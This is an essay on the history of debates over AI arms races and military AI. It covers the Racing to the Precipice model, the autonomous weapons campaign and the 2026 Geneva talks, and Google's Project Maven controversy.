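Cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point also expected no ban on human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the Singularity with them and described the conversation in a footnote to a 2010 paper. The LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the footnote. When asked whether the armed forces or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks, the consensus was that they would not, because prevention "would only increase the chances" that a foreign power would create it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once governments understood the stakes. By that reasoning, American officials would see risks in an American AI but far greater risks in a Chinese one.

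A footnote about one discussion is weak evidence about American policy, especially since cadets do not make policy. The consensus was also a prediction, and someone can predict that a government will race while thinking it shouldn't.

Enthusiasts for the Singularity had argued that competition between countries would defeat any regulation of AI, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. An extended abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gives the argument in more detail.

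Shulman and his co-author, Stuart Armstrong, thought drones mattered little to the balance between leading militaries, because a country slightly behind in drone warfare can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and all research speeds up. A government with an "AI Manhattan Project" could have advanced AI to itself for months or even years. In that time it could move many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Similar gaps had separated the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

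They also thought that building AI was more dangerous than building the bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had checked whether a nuclear test might set the atmosphere alight and found it extremely improbable, so history offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Many scholars believed AI carried a real risk of such an accident. Everyone would bear that risk, while the country that built AI first would get most of the benefit, and countries with "cavalier attitudes regarding risk" would tend to lead.

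States would therefore gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would be harder to make work. Verifying compliance would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of researchers and computers, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

This version of the race argument explains both why a state would race and why the race could kill everyone. Later writers have emphasised one point or the other. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, favours a lead for democracies, partly because a tight race would leave no room for caution. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also make the race extremely dangerous.

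The economist James Miller took the race argument further than most. Under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he posted scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. The president's experts believe the Chinese AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and destroying China would give the American team a decade to make its own AI safe. The scenario exposes a weakness in the race argument. If losing is treated as the end of everything, the argument can justify almost anything the leading side does, including acts far more extreme than helping an army build AI.

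### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of the race, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on catastrophic risks, published it in October 2013. The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, was a co-author. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

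Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when μ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In their first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en),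 which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams and enmity 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability or if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Extra teams usually add danger, but a larger field can be safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a good deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager,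 2023) later modelled states under the same three conditions of knowledge and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

The 2013 model does not distinguish military teams from civilian ones. In the model, an army can change the danger only by changing the number of teams, the enmity between them or what they know. If two governments merged five half-hostile companies into two fully hostile national projects, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%, according to the table. If there were only three companies at the start, it would rise from 33% to 50%. A researcher who joins an existing military project adds no team to the race. Founding a careful rival does add one, which is a problem for Yudkowsky and Goertzel, who both hoped to build advanced AI first.

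The model also gives the race argument limited support. If one of five fully hostile teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. The race argument depends on some teams being more careful than others, but Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same motives.

The model also leaves out the harm that a working AI could do. If an army builds a perfectly safe AI and uses it to conquer its neighbours, the model treats the project as a success and includes the neighbours' loss only as enmity. Its results therefore don't address a pacifist's objection to the project.

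Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality. His comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He doubted that safety and speed always conflict, since customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. An army that refused to buy unreliable software would also reward careful developers.

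A year before the model appeared, a commenter who evidently worked at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in the LessWrong thread *AI Risk and Opportunity* that military development of AI "should be prioritised over commercial and academic development, if possible". The commenter gave no reason. One possible reason, based on the model, is that military control might mean fewer teams and better-kept secrets, though greater enmity between states could cancel the benefit.

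### The whistleblower pledge

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance. The LessWrong post *Snowdenizing UFAI* (2013) drew a lesson from the leaks for secret projects that might build "UFAI", or unfriendly AI. It described American defence and intelligence agencies as a top candidate to create general AI, and predicted that they would ignore internal warnings. It proposed that AI researchers promise to fight unsafe development through internal channels in their organizations, by working with outside allies, or by telling the public.

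The author expected the pledge to work mainly by making managers suspicious, whether or not anyone leaked. After Snowden's leaks, intelligence agencies had begun to require two people to work together on sensitive files, and they were probably turning away good candidates. Such precautions slow work down, and they would also slow a secret AI project if its managers believed that many of the cleverest people in the field might be against them.

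One commenter thought it likely that some researchers would not sign the pledge, and that the government would prefer to hire them, or signers who would credibly agree to break it for the sake of national security. The pledge would then mainly "reduce the fraction of people in any government AI effort" who cared about Friendliness at all. Someone who appears to be the post's author agreed in a reply that this was the key question, and suggested that serious AI would need a new generation of researchers, among whom the pledge might become the norm.

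Who was right depends on how scarce the necessary talent is. The author took Yudkowsky to believe that only a few exceptional people could build general AI. If most of them signed the pledge, a secret project could not easily replace them. But the author also accepted that ordinary scientists would eventually be able to do the work, and then the project would go ahead with nobody inside to object. The same objection applies to any safety-minded researcher who turns down military work, because the job may go to someone who cares less about safety.

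Other commenters doubted that managers had much to fear from leaks. One put the number of Americans with high security clearances at 5 million and guessed that there had been 10 or 20 leaks on ethical grounds in two decades. Exposure might also make a government speed up its project and hide it better. If one country came to distrust its scientists more than a rival distrusted its own, it would fall behind.

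Another commenter, who did not expect to ever have the skills to build an AI, pledged instead to support anyone who suffered great personal loss for exposing a dangerous project. This avoids the hiring problem, because a government would not want to recruit the people promising the money, and the researchers need not declare themselves in advance.

### Whether to alert governments

Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* he added that a powerful state might steal or destroy projects abroad. As far as he could tell, intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for such projects, and he thought they might not notice superintelligence coming. Private individuals would have the most influence while states remained oblivious, so activists might do best to plan for that case even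 if they thought it less likely. He also recalled that the US military controlled the scientists and engineers who built the atomic bomb. A safety researcher inside a government project could expect to be in the same position.

*Superintelligence 28* summarises Bostrom's remedy for the race as collaboration, starting as early as possible, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most. He suggested that people begin by promoting a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle rules out a superintelligence that one country's armed forces build to gain an advantage over the others, but it does not rule out defence funding.

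States could collaborate only if their governments took the subject seriously, which some people thought was dangerous. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* describes a warning from a friend of its author that governments might start a race sooner if the idea of one became widely known. The author held two private conversations before deciding to post, and remained unsure whether it would be bad for governments to hear of the idea, since they might also restrain a "Wild West" of private developers. Commenters disagreed about who should be in charge. One argued that two governments could at least negotiate a treaty, while another replied that governments had "some really scary terminal values". This uncertainty may partly explain why people on LessWrong discussed the military much more often than they approached it.

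In March 2015 a member of the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested that people concerned with AI safety could start a company that wrote safety-critical AI software, "say for piloting killer drones". They would learn to produce very reliable code, and would have a team ready to build Friendly AI once that became possible. The commenter did not discuss whom the drones would kill, or whether a company that depended on selling drone software would still want to change its business by then.

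## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

In March 2015, a member of the *Superintelligence* reading group proposed a company to write software for killer drones. Four months later, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking the United Nations to ban weapons of roughly that kind. The Future of Life Institute, a year-old organisation that worked on extreme risks from new technologies, helped organise the letter. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

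Human Rights Watch and other humanitarian groups had already launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. According to GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston, the letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also warned about losing control of advanced AI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who worked on it with him, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

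Several of the signers were already prominent in the AI safety community. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists among the signers the centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. The institute at one point counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signers, according to a copy of the letter published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

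### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) classes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a set of criteria as an autonomous weapon. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The signers thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and the attack near Bakhmut came about nine years after the letter.

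The signers' greatest fear was that the weapons would spread. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them, and in time terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy them on the black market. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", well suited to assassination and to killing members of one ethnic group. The signers expected a global arms race if any major power pushed ahead, so they wanted governments to act before it started.

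The letter also appealed to AI researchers' professional interests. Most chemists and biologists do not want to build weapons and have supported treaties against chemical and biological ones. AI researchers who did build weapons might "tarnish their field" and provoke a backlash that deprived the public of AI's benefits. The letter does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, and it accepts that AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians.

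The signers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but did not define "offensive" or "meaningful". According to an article in The Conversation (2015) that introduced the letter, armed forces could still use any defensive technology. That clearly includes the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, but it is less clear whether it includes a drone that circles above an army's own trenches and attacks whoever comes near.

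Signing the letter only expressed an opinion. Signers could still take Pentagon money, or even work on the weapons in question, until governments agreed on a ban.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 Tegmark announced the institute's new pledge in Stockholm. The Future of Life Institute (2018) reported that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had already signed it, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reports that Google DeepMind and its three co-founders also signed, a month after DeepMind's parent company published its own weapons pledge.

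The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) states that no machine should be left to decide whether to kill a person, and calls on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since those laws do not exist, its signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

That pledge rules out only part of the closest of the four ways to work with the military. A signer may still take a defence grant, sell the armed forces a general product, build them a supply system under contract, or design a bomb that a human aims. Software that recommends people to strike also seems to be allowed, as long as a person makes the decision, even if they spend only a few seconds on each name. The word "support" might also cover a company that rents computers to a drone maker, but the pledge leaves its scope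 unclear.

The pledge is stricter than the letter in that it omits the word "offensive", so it covers a sentry gun that shoots intruders without human approval. But it has no monitoring or penalties, and a company that abandons it risks only its reputation. Beneath the text is a list of 30 countries that had endorsed a ban, which includes China but not the United States or Russia.

### Cheap weapons and the problem of checking

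Later events have supported the signers' claim that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out that the Lancet tracks targets with a small computing module made by Nvidia. They also cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries.

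The same facts make a ban hard to verify, as Goertzel objected in 2009. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he told Luisa Rodriguez that a country can count its rival's tanks and aircraft but has no good way, short of fighting, to find out whose swarming algorithm is better.

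A ban could be useful even if it missed some violations. A terrorist can modify one drone in secret, but the massacres the signers feared would take thousands of autonomous drones, and an industry that makes and sells that many is hard to hide. This is a better answer to the worry about black markets than to the worry about great powers, which already have drone factories and could keep the forbidden software ready for a war.

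### Whether rivals would build them anyway

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous", according to *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Tegmark wrote a reply with Russell and Walsh. The case against restraint is that soldiers from countries that obey a ban would suffer when they faced countries that don't. Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster.

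The signers also expected rivals to follow any power that went ahead, which was why they wanted all of them to stop together. The disagreement is therefore about whether the main military powers would join a ban and keep to it. The 1997 landmine treaty is a mixed precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet most countries gave up the weapon. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty because they thought they might need mines against a neighbour that had never signed.

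Scharre doubts that "arms race" describes military AI spending, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. He worries instead about a race in speed. Trading programs that react to each other in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes in financial markets, and exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently. Two armies of fast machines might escalate in the same way, in what he calls a "flash war", but there would be no outside body to halt the fighting as an exchange halts trading.

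### Human judgement and machine error

The pledge gives practical reasons and also a moral one, that there may be nobody culpable when a machine decides to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that people who use these weapons probably will not know exactly who or what they will hit, which makes it hard to judge whether an attack is lawful.

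Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful, and that machines may make fewer mistakes. Jimmy Wales made a similar case for his smart machine gun in 2001. If machines do make fewer mistakes, anyone who keeps to the pledge must accept that some people will die who would have lived if a machine had been used. It matters that someone can be held responsible, but civilians might not accept a greater risk of being killed to ensure it.

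A low average error rate may not be enough, though, because the worst mistakes tend to come in situations that nobody has seen before. The interview with Scharre covers the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he did not pass the warning on, although protocol required it. Scharre doubts that anyone could train a system to make that call, because there are no data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. The case concerns early warning rather than a drone choosing a target, and one correct decision does not show that humans would usually get such decisions right.

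### Distraction or preparation

Some members of the AI safety community thought that the campaign distracted from their main concern, which was that machines might not do what their owners want. The letter was about weapons that work as their owners intend, and a treaty on drones would not solve the problem they were worried about. They also thought that a public fight with defence ministries might make the ministries less willing to listen to them later.

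Others saw the campaign as a way for researchers and diplomats to practise, on a definite case, for the
 day when rival states would have to agree on limits for much more powerful AI. Scharre offered a more direct link when he said that keeping humans in control of warfare was "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. If armies get used to handing decisions to machines for the sake of speed, they will hand the same decisions to more capable systems, whether or not anyone has learned to control those systems.

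The fear of distraction looks exaggerated in hindsight. By 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues were complaining instead that autonomous weapons had received "comparatively little attention of late" next to superintelligent AI, although the danger from weapons "requires fewer assumptions". The institute itself moved on to general AI. In 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement has about 134,000 signatures, compared with about 34,000 for the weapons letter.

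The evidence that the campaign helped the later cause is weaker. The institute reused its method of open letters, but it had no weapons treaty to build on. Checking compliance is also a different problem, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can examine the software on every drone.

### Narrower limits

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who work at Harvard and MIT, agreed that ideally nobody would develop autonomous weapons. But the major powers had already committed themselves to doing so. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones within two years, and China and Russia had set 2028 to 2030 as the start of large-scale automation. They wrote that the time to discuss a full ban "seems increasingly in the past".

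Their main argument is that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, even if they kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. A government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home. Strong countries could invade weak ones with less political risk, and the weak might turn to terrorism because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops. Small clashes between equally strong countries would become more common, and any of them might escalate. Better weapons make all of this worse, so engineers cannot solve the problem by improving the software.

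They therefore proposed limits short of a ban:

- Armies should keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, and use autonomous weapons alongside soldiers rather than in place of them.
- Governments should publish what their weapons can do and where they have used them, and admit watchdogs to the command centres.
- States should agree on levels of autonomy and on which levels are acceptable.
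- Universities and companies should declare how much military work they will allow.

They opposed restrictions on general AI hardware and software as futile, and feared that armies would bring secrecy and censorship into civilian research. They also distrusted the usual reassurance that there is a "human in the loop". They argued that the phrase once implied hands-on remote control but now often means a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

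The proposal about soldiers follows most directly from the argument and is the hardest to imagine a government adopting. It asks leaders to put their own troops at risk so that going to war does not become easier. Disclosure is easier to ask for, because a parliament can demand it without waiting for a rival to agree.

Scharre also thinks a total ban is unrealistic, given how much armies stand to gain. He told Rodriguez that American officers generally want humans to stay in control, although official policy does not require a human in the loop. He said that what works in battle will ultimately decide the matter. He expects the shift to machine-speed war to take decades. He wants some equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers, but admitted that he did not know how to limit the speed of warfare in practice.

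### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The diplomats, meanwhile, had made slow progress. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and a year later, more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

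The experts finished their text in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had much of its substance removed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a longer summary of the Post's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they cut requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

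Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations on a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

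The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The conference did not decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains, and the experts will also recommend which. The mandate does not require the instrument to forbid any weapons.

The United States argued for voluntary norms, which states can revise as the technology changes but can also ignore. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and that law does forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Most of the governments present replied that the law was not written with machines choosing targets in mind.

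The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. It goes beyond the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument rather than a set of elements for one. Tegmark, by contrast, said states had agreed that it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto it but would be free to stay away.

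## Google, DeepMind and Project Maven, 2014 to 2025

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, it reportedly agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands. That promise was broader than the pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind signed in 2018. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Hassabis first spoke about it in public that August at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), his real aim there was to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

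### The condition in the 2014 sale

Nobody has published the sale agreement, and accounts of the condition differ. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) gives the strictest wording, quoting Hassabis as saying that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In August 2024 TIME described a promise about military and surveillance uses, while Billy Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025) refers to military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo said to Hassabis that Hassabis had signed a contract ruling out military use, Hassabis defended Google's later change of policy and did not dispute that the contract existed.

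Hodson's article predates that controversy and relies largely on anonymous sources. It describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board, but mentions no military clause. Google almost certainly promised something, but outsiders do not know the terms, how long they ran, or what DeepMind could do if Google broke them. The ethics board met only once, according to TIME.

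Taken literally, Hassabis's version was much stricter than the 2018 pledge, because it forbade selling even general-purpose products to an army. But it covered only DeepMind's technology, so the rest of Google was free to work for the Pentagon.

### What Project Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 with a team of six, none of them an expert in AI. The Pentagon had far more drone video than people to watch it, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted in the blog post *On the referendum #31*. A team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of the work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a PowerPoint slide.

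Maven was meant to automate the counting. People labelled objects in more than 150,000 images, and a neural network learned from them to find similar objects in new footage. It needed so many images because a truck looks different from different heights and angles. Analysts tried early versions and told the developers what was going wrong. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding, analysts began using the first algorithms on drone missions against Islamic State.

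The software marked objects, and a person decided whether they mattered. It did not aim or fire anything. But an analyst can rewind drone video to see who planted a roadside bomb and where they went afterwards, and the Bulletin article acknowledged that such footage can help determine whether someone may be attacked.

Google became a subcontractor in 2017. According to 9to5Google, it supplied machine-learning software for object recognition and said the Pentagon would use it only on unclassified data, to flag images for people to review. This was a tool under contract, the third of the four ways to work with the military. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. In company emails later leaked to the press, the figure was $15 million and was expected to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue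 of about $111 billion in 2017, so the contract mattered mainly as a way into the defence market.

### The staff letter

Most Google employees learned of Maven early in 2018, when a colleague wrote about it on the company's internal social network without permission. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) recounts that several senior engineers had already objected in private. A group of employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in April, and eventually nearly 5,000.

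The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reproduces the full text.

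Much of the rest of the letter concerned Google's interests. The signers warned that Maven would damage the brand, make it harder to recruit, and lose the trust of users who already feared "biased and weaponized AI". They thought Microsoft and Amazon's participation made the work no less risky for Google, which reached into billions of people's lives. They also wrote that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its technology to others.

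Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At a weekly staff meeting, a woman who had left a job at the Department of Defense to avoid military work asked how she could tell management that such work was not acceptable. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. The organisers made sure someone asked about Maven every week and kept count of the people who left because of it. Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, put the number at about a dozen in mid-May.

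Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, was one of those who left. "It was such a betrayal," she told Kowitt. She had thought she worked for a company that organised information, and found it "building several steps toward killer drones flying around".

Google told staff around the start of June that it would not renew the contract. Pichai later played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to the people who built AI. Many of those people had signed the letter, so the protest may still have decided the matter.

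### What the AI Principles ruled out

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

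The staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology and got a narrower one, which might have allowed Maven itself. Maven's software found vehicles in video, and Google could have argued that its principal purpose was to save analysts' time and that any injury would depend on a person acting on the results. A critic could have answered that finding people to attack "directly facilitates" injury, but Google would have decided whether the ban applied. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, had doubts about the wording on the day it came out. Google also stated on the page that the list "may evolve".

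Pichai wrote that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Under the principles, Google was also to consider whether it was offering a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom, which is close to the distinction between selling an army a general product and building it a tool.

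The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

### The case against leaving

Defence officials thought Google's withdrawal was a mistake, and not only for commercial reasons. The Bulletin article had set out several of their reasons before the protest began. Russia and China were racing to adapt AI to espionage and war. The Pentagon could not keep up without help from companies and universities outside the usual defence contractors, because the best AI research was done there. Someone had to make military AI reliable, and it would be odd to leave that to less capable engineers.

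Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, accepted that Maven might contribute to a strike, but said it might just as easily save lives. He also accused Google of inconsistency, because it had opened an AI research centre in China whose results he expected to reach the Chinese military. This complaint is fair to make against Google's management but weaker against the protesters, some of whom campaigned that summer against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China.

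Some leaders of other technology companies agreed with the officials. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that a company that withdraws has less say in how armed forces use new technology. His argument depends on how much say a supplier has. A subcontractor on a small pilot project probably has little, though Google's skills were rare enough that the Pentagon might have listened.

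Work's claim about saving lives depends on whether a shortage of analysts had been limiting the number of strikes, which neither side could say in 2018. Software that identifies vehicles more accurately should lead to fewer attacks on the wrong ones. But if the shortage had been limiting strikes, faster analysis would also allow more of them, and more civilians might die even though each strike was more accurate.

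Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works extensively for armed forces, became a leading supplier, and the Maven system later used Anthropic's Claude. People who make the race argument conclude that Google gave up its influence and prevented nothing. The signers had partly answered them in advance by rejecting the idea that a company may do something wrong because another company will do it otherwise. They also hoped for a policy, which at a leading AI company could influence others in a way that leaving one contract could not.

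### How many protesters argued from AI safety

The available evidence suggests that very few of the letter's nearly 5,000 signers were worried about losing control of advanced AI, although nobody asked them for their reasons. The letter never mentions that possibility. Its objections are to war, surveillance, responsibility for deaths and damage to Google's reputation. The closest it comes to a concern about how AI systems behave is the phrase "biased and weaponized AI".

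Laura Nolan objected to helping build killer drones. The people who resigned in May cited ethical concerns and a lack of transparency. Managers had called the American military "our" military, but some employees outside the United States did not see it as theirs. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and took part in the protest, told Kowitt that she saw few other checks on the power of technology companies. Her argument was partly about labour, in that she thought people who build a product should have a say in its use. That argument carried over to the walkout of 20,000 employees against sexual harassment that November. A year after she resigned, Nolan warned that autonomous weapons might behave unpredictably and cause large accidents. This is much closer to a safety argument, but it was not the reason she gave for leaving.

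People in the AI safety community did sympathise with the protest. Hassabis had been open about his reservations over military AI, according to Defense One (2018). In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founders had signed the 2015 weapons letter, counted Google's withdrawal among the successes of a broad "AI community". But he put it under staff organising and discussed the campaigns for safe AI under a separate heading. The protest came mainly from people with older objections to military research, much like those of the computer scientists who opposed DARPA's battlefield plans in the 1980s.

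### The DeepMind letter of 2024

DeepMind gradually lost the independence that had protected its 2014 condition. Its leaders tried to secure more autonomy from Google in 2021 and failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. Google Cloud sold software containing DeepMind's technology, and its customers included the American and Israeli governments and their armed forces.

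Staff elsewhere in the company had opposed some of this work for years. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that Google and Amazon workers had published an anonymous letter against Project Nimbus, the contract under which both companies supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google also had a direct contract with Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told the magazine that the lab might have been unhappy about military work in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

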